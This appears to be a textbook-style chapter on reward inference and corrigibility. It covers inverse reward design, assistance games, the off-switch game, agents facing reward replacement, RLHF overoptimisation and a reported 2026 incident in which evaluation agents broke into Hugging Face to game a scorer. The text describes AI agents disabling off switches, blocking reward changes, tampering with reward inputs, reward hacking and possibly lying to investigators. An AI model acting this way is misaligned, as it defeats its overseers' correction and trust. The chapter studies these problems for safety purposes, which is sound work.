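A designer usually writes a reward with particular situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that the agent treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, and trust it less outside those situations.

They assume that both the written reward and the true one are weighted sums of features, with weights $\tilde w$ and $w^*$. The designer tests her reward in a training environment $\tilde M$. She is more likely to choose a particular $\tilde w$ if it leads to behaviour there that is good by her true standards:

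$$P(\tilde w|w^*,\tilde M)\propto e^{\beta\,w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}$$

Here $\tilde\phi$ is the average feature count of an agent that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$, and $\beta$ measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' theorem then gives a probability for each possible true reward:

$$P(w^*|\tilde w,\tilde M)\propto\frac{e^{\beta\,w^*\cdot\tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w^*)}\,P(w^*)$$

The term $\tilde Z(w^*)$ adds up the exponential over every reward the designer could have written. This step takes the most computation because each reward requires solving a planning problem. One approximation sums over a random sample of rewards instead. Another uses ordinary maximum-entropy IRL, as if the agent had watched $\beta$ demonstrations with feature counts $\tilde\phi$.

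If the training environment contains no lava, every reward the designer could have written leads to a lava count of zero. The weight on lava then cancels out of the formula, so the agent learns nothing about that weight from the written reward, even if the written reward sets it to zero.

Knowing that it doesn't know is no use to the agent if it then plans for the average reward. Suppose it can reach exit R, which pays 2, by a direct route of three moves, the first of which crosses lava, or by a detour of five moves. It considers −10, 0 and 10 equally likely as the reward for crossing lava. On average the direct route is worth 1.62 and the detour 1.31, so it crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the agent sample several rewards from its distribution and choose the path $\xi$ that does best under the worst of them:

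$$\xi^*=\arg\max_{\xi}\min_{w\in\{w_i\}}w\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

The worst case for the direct route is −10 + 1.62 = −8.38, so the agent now takes the detour. The researchers found that taking the worst case separately at each step was more robust in practice. No single sampled reward then has to assign low values to every kind of terrain at once.

They tested the method in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the designer wanted the robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The test maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted how often the robot entered a lava cell in four versions of the problem:

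- The robot could recognise lava, but the designer hadn't thought about it.
- Two sensors agreed about the terrain in training, but in the test one took lava for the target and the other took it for grass.
- The robot saw only 50 numbers for each cell, and the designer fitted her reward to examples of dirt, grass and target.
- The robot saw the same numbers, but the designer built a classifier for the three known terrains and attached her reward to its output.

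In the first two versions, the robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that followed the written reward literally often drove into it. In the second, the robot using inverse reward design also headed for targets that both sensors recognised. The third version gave similar results, even though nothing in the robot's input identified lava. The fourth was much harder for every method because the classifier had to label each lava cell as one of the terrains it knew, so there was a fair chance that it would label at least one as the target.

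The experiment uses simulated designers and small maps. A robot that plans for the worst case avoids unfamiliar things, including good ones such as an unexpected pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will work better than always staying away. The method also fails if no reward in the agent's prior is close to the true one.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a robot a reason to ask questions and a person a reason to answer helpfully by treating their interaction as a game, now usually called an assistance game. The person and the robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $s$ is the state of the environment, $a^H$ is the person's action and $a^R$ is the robot's. Only the person knows $\theta$, which describes her preferences.

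An assistance game corrects a mistake in the simplest use of IRL, which is to infer a person's reward and give it to the robot. Someone who makes coffee every morning evidently wants coffee, but a robot given her reward would want coffee for itself, which is not what she wants. In an assistance game, the robot's objective is always to increase her reward, and it gets better at this as it learns what she likes.

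Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an expert demonstration is not always the best way to teach such a robot. In their example, a person can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot watches and then makes 90 of either item or 50 of each. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ to her and each staple $1-\theta$. If $\theta$ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, so an expert demonstration would be two staples. The robot would conclude that $\theta$ is below 0.5 and make 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but the robot makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her. She does better by making one of each whenever $\theta$ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

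The same thing happened in a simulated navigation task. An expert went straight to the place with the highest reward and stayed there, so the robot learned little about anywhere else. A demonstrator who was trying to teach visited every area of high reward. Across 500 random rewards, the robot did significantly better after the teaching demonstrations than after the expert's. However, the simulated teacher knew exactly how the robot would interpret her, which real people don't know.

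Computing the best strategy for both players is also hard, even though the robot only has to keep track of the current state and its beliefs about $\theta$. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes planning with those beliefs as intractable in real time, and gives an exact solution only for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies players who meet repeatedly and learn as they go. Its algorithms approach at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the reward of the best joint policy. It also proves that, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

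The experiments have been small too. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier work used little grids, at most about ten reward parameters, and goals such as collecting lemons. The standard game also keeps $\theta$ fixed, so it doesn't cover people whose preferences change or robots that might change them.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot would want to let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action but doesn't know its value to the person, $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

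Suppose the robot believes that $U$ is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4.

- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who knows the value is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because she allows the action only when it is good.

So the robot should defer, even though no one has programmed it to be obedient, because its objective is to satisfy her preferences and her decision is evidence about them. If lightning or a person choosing at random pressed the switch, the press would give no information about her preferences, and deferring could never beat the better of the other two options.

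In general, if she lets the robot act with probability $\pi^H(U)$, the gain from deferring is

$$\Delta=E\big[\pi^H(U)\,U\big]-\max\big(E[U],0\big)$$

With a perfectly rational person, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative, but it shrinks as the robot grows more certain. The next table keeps the values of +10 and −20 and varies the robot's confidence that the action is good. The last column gives the human error rate above which the robot should stop deferring, assuming the person errs equally often whether the action is good or bad.

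| Confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Defer to a perfect judge | Gain from deferring | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 6 | 43% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of what a person wants gains nothing by deferring to her. If it also thinks she might occasionally make a mistake, it should disable its off switch. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for a version in which the person first communicates her preferences. If she isn't fully rational, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain about those preferences.

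Sometimes it is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, which shouldn't offer the child a big red button. For a robot whose beliefs about $U$ follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, they separate the two considerations:

$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,E\left[\frac{d\pi^H}{dU}\right]-|\mu|\Pr(C)$$

The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how strongly the person's decision depends on the action's value. The second term is the robot's expected loss if she overruled its best guess at random. Here $C$ is the event that she overrules that guess.

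The more serious objection is that the robot's uncertainty may be wrong, so an error in the inferred reward can make it ignore the person who could correct that error. Suppose the right probability is 60%, but the robot's prior or its model of the person has led it to 99%. She makes mistakes 5% of the time, which is above the 2% limit in the table, so the robot acts without deferring to her. At the right probability, acting has an expected value of −2, while deferring has an expected value of 5.3.

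Making the robot very uncertain on purpose is not a good solution. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence, and excess uncertainty did more harm when they had more actions to choose from. Asking also takes the person's time, which the game does not include. The robot should stop asking when the loss from taking that time exceeds the gain from deferring shown in the table.

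The game also assumes that the robot can learn about $U$ only from her decision. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about $U$ from that source and then decide. In the example, this is worth 6 if the source is perfect, the same as deferring to a perfect judge and more than deferring to a person who errs.

### An agent that foresees a new reward

Designers can correct an agent by switching it off or by replacing its reward. If they discover that an inferred reward is wrong, they will want to install a better one. Whether the agent cooperates depends on whether it judges what happens after the change by the old reward or the new one.

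Suppose an agent in cell 2 is pursuing task A. After its next move, a programmer will replace the agent's reward with that of task B. The agent can use that move to block the change, which leaves it in cell 2 with its old reward. Here are four ways it might judge its options.

| Reward used to judge the future | Value if it blocks | Value if it doesn't | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whichever reward is in force at each step | 3.24 | 1.8 | Blocks the change |
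| Its present reward, knowing it will follow the new one later | 3.24 | 1.8 | Blocks the change |
| Its present reward, planning as if it will always follow it | 3.24 | 3.6 | Goes left, then turns round after the change |
| What the programmer really wants, with the change as evidence | 1.62 | 1.8 | Goes right |

The first two agents both block the change, but for different reasons. If the new rewards were ten times as large, at 10 and 20, the first agent would use a move to bring the change about. The second would still block it, because it judges outcomes by its present reward, which gives only 2 for leaving through R.

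Everitt and colleagues analyse the same choices in a grid with rocks and diamonds. The agent should collect diamonds, but its initial reward favours rocks. Visiting the user corrects this, and the agent can also reach tiles that change the reward directly. An agent of the first type changes the reward to include both rocks and diamonds, then collects both. The second type avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks. The third neither seeks nor avoids the user, and ends up collecting diamonds. The fourth goes to the user as soon as it can, provided it knows she is trustworthy.

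The second type's behaviour has long been a concern. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proves that an agent will not choose to change its objective if it judges the change by its current objective. This protects a good reward from accidental changes, but it also keeps a bad reward in place.

The third type looks safest for a designer who expects to make corrections, but its plans can be wasteful because it never prepares for changes it could have predicted. In the corridor, for example, it walks to cell 1 and back. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce agents of this type, since it updates its value estimates as if the agent will act optimally for its present reward from then on.

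The fourth type does prepare for corrections, but to interpret them it relies on the designer to specify how they relate to the user's true wishes. It can't learn this relationship from experience because it never observes the true reward. If the specification is wrong, the agent may treat a genuine correction as uninformative. It may also value information so highly that it uses unacceptable ways to obtain it, such as interrogating the user by force.

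Everitt and colleagues derive their results from causal diagrams, not from experiments with trained agents. One of their assumptions is that the reward function influences the world only through the agent's actions. An agent with no reason to interfere with its reward function might still tamper with the function's inputs. In one of their examples, an agent gets its reward by covering its camera with pictures of diamonds.

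### Rewards from comparisons

People can rarely write a perfect chatbot answer, but they can often say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these judgements to train language models. As *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) explains, RLHF and IRL both learn desired behaviour from people, but IRL uses expert demonstrations while RLHF uses comparisons.

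The mathematics is similar too. A common assumption is that someone prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

$$P(y_1\succ y_2)=\frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)}+e^{r(y_2)}}$$

This is the Boltzmann model with two options and $\beta=1$. If people choose the first answer 73% of the time, its reward is 1 higher than the second's. A neural network called a reward model learns scores that fit the recorded choices, and can then score answers that nobody has judged.

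The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the rest of the process. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to an earlier version of itself, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that the quantity to maximise is roughly

$$E\big[r(y)\big]-\lambda\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

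where $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses that the target is therefore a model of human judgement, not the judgement itself. It summarises earlier work on why the two differ: feedback is sparse, the people who give it are inconsistent and often not experts, and the reward model is trained on only a small part of possible behaviour.

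### Recovering a reward from a trained model

Researchers can also apply IRL to the language model itself to infer a reward from its behaviour. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) proves that the objective of supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to that of an IRL method called inverse soft-Q learning. Supervised fine-tuning looks like behaviour cloning because it trains a model to copy expert answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

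The two equations behind GenPQR, the method for learning from records alone, show why. When a model writes text, each action adds a token, so the next state $s'$ is certain, and without discounting the equations combine to give

$$\log\pi(a|s)=r(s,a)+V(s')-V(s)$$

The right-hand side is the reward after potential shaping, with $V$ as the potential. The log-probability of each token is therefore a reward that leads to the same behaviour. *Beyond Imitation* extracts a reward for every token in this way, measured relative to a baseline, and uses it for further reinforcement learning. Many other rewards would also explain the model.

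*IR³* (2026) uses IRL to audit language models trained with RLHF. It reconstructs the objective a model seems to have learned as a separate reward network, then uses interpretability methods to look inside that network for features associated with reward hacking, so that developers can repair them. According to the paper, few others had used IRL to inspect language models after training. An audit like this can suggest where to look for problems, but a reward that fits the model's behaviour on the tested prompts may not predict its behaviour elsewhere.

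Auditing would be easier if developers kept the reward and policy separate from the start. *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) proposes learning the reward from expert data without training a policy at the same time. Automated critics would then search the reward for mistakes, and people would approve each correction. Several agents could share the corrected reward. But without training a policy, developers can't see what an agent does when it tries to maximise the reward, which is a useful test.

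### Optimising against a reward model

A reward model can be accurate on most answers and still fail when a policy searches for high scores. Suppose half of a language model's answers are poor (true value 0), 49% are good (true value 1), and 1% are confident nonsense (true value −1), but the reward model scores the nonsense at 2. A developer generates $n$ answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

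| Answers generated | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 16 | 1.15 | 0.70 |
| 64 | 1.47 | 0.05 |
| 256 | 1.92 | −0.85 |

The reward model scores 99% of the answers correctly. A little selection by score improves quality, because it mostly filters out poor answers, but a lot of selection favors the nonsense answers that the model wrongly scores highly. The score rises throughout, so a developer who watched only the score would think the answers were still improving.

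Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in language models in 2023. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges, so they could measure the supposed true reward as often as they liked. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) recounts that the gold reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence and then declined. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall with methods that train directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *The Veto Variable* points out that the gold model was itself a stand-in, so applying the result to human judgement requires a further inference.

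Errors in a reward model cause a decline only if they favour answers that optimisation will find. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model whose scores are all too high by the same constant. It still ranks every answer correctly, so selecting by its score does no harm. The same paper describes a prompt change after which the measured match between a model's explanations and the reference rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The score rose because the model had started to copy the expected wording, and it was no better at identifying defects.

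*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to score well on surface features of legal writing, with no penalty for failing to give an answer. The model became wordier, used more citations and jargon, and avoided committing itself, but it answered no more of the 84 held-out questions correctly. This behavior was the best policy for the reward it received. The study is small, but the fault would have been hard to spot from the reward alone.

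Developers can limit the damage by optimising less, but they need independent evidence to know when to stop. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) combines several models and uses a small set of answers with trusted scores to set each model's weight. It notes that developers usually can't obtain the true reward at will. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the final system with human judgements not used in training, along with adversarial prompts and safety tests.

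### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. An early account, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, said the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, sent investigators to OpenAI and published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) in August. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, describes how the agents worked together for days to make the scorer accept cheats. The attack became part of their research into the scorer, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026).

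This resembles reward hacking, since the agents worked on the measure of success instead of the task. But the evaluation's score may not be the reward they were trained on, and the finding doesn't establish what training taught them to want. Working out their motive is also an inverse problem, because stealing the answers and fooling the scorer would both have led to a high score. It helps that the investigators had the agents' written reasoning as well as their actions. But they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, to search the records, and according to their report, quoted in Mother Jones, they weren't confident they would have noticed if the model had lied.

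### Questions to settle before deployment

1. What is the worst thing the agent could do if its reward is wrong, and could anyone undo it? The answer determines how much evidence the remaining questions need.
2. Where did the evidence for the reward come from, and what will the agent meet that was absent there? Its uncertainty should be wide for anything new, including things that its features can't describe.
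3. Do the other rewards that fit the evidence lead to acceptable behaviour in the new setting? If they don't, collect demonstrations or comparisons that distinguish them.
4. How does the demonstrator make mistakes, and how much would the inferred reward change under another plausible account of them?
5. Whose preferences does the reward represent, and at what time? If the agent can influence them, decide beforehand which kinds of influence are allowed.
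6. What does the agent do when plausible rewards disagree? It might ask, stop or choose the safest option, and each of these has a cost that the designer should estimate.
7. Who can stop the agent, how often will they be wrong, and can the agent get round them? Its willingness to defer shouldn't be the only thing that keeps the switch working.
8. By which reward does the agent judge a future change to its reward? Test this by announcing a replacement and giving the agent a harmless way to prevent it.
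9. What independent measure will show that the agent is doing what people want? Keep it out of training, check it at several levels of optimisation, and decide in advance how large a fall will end the deployment.
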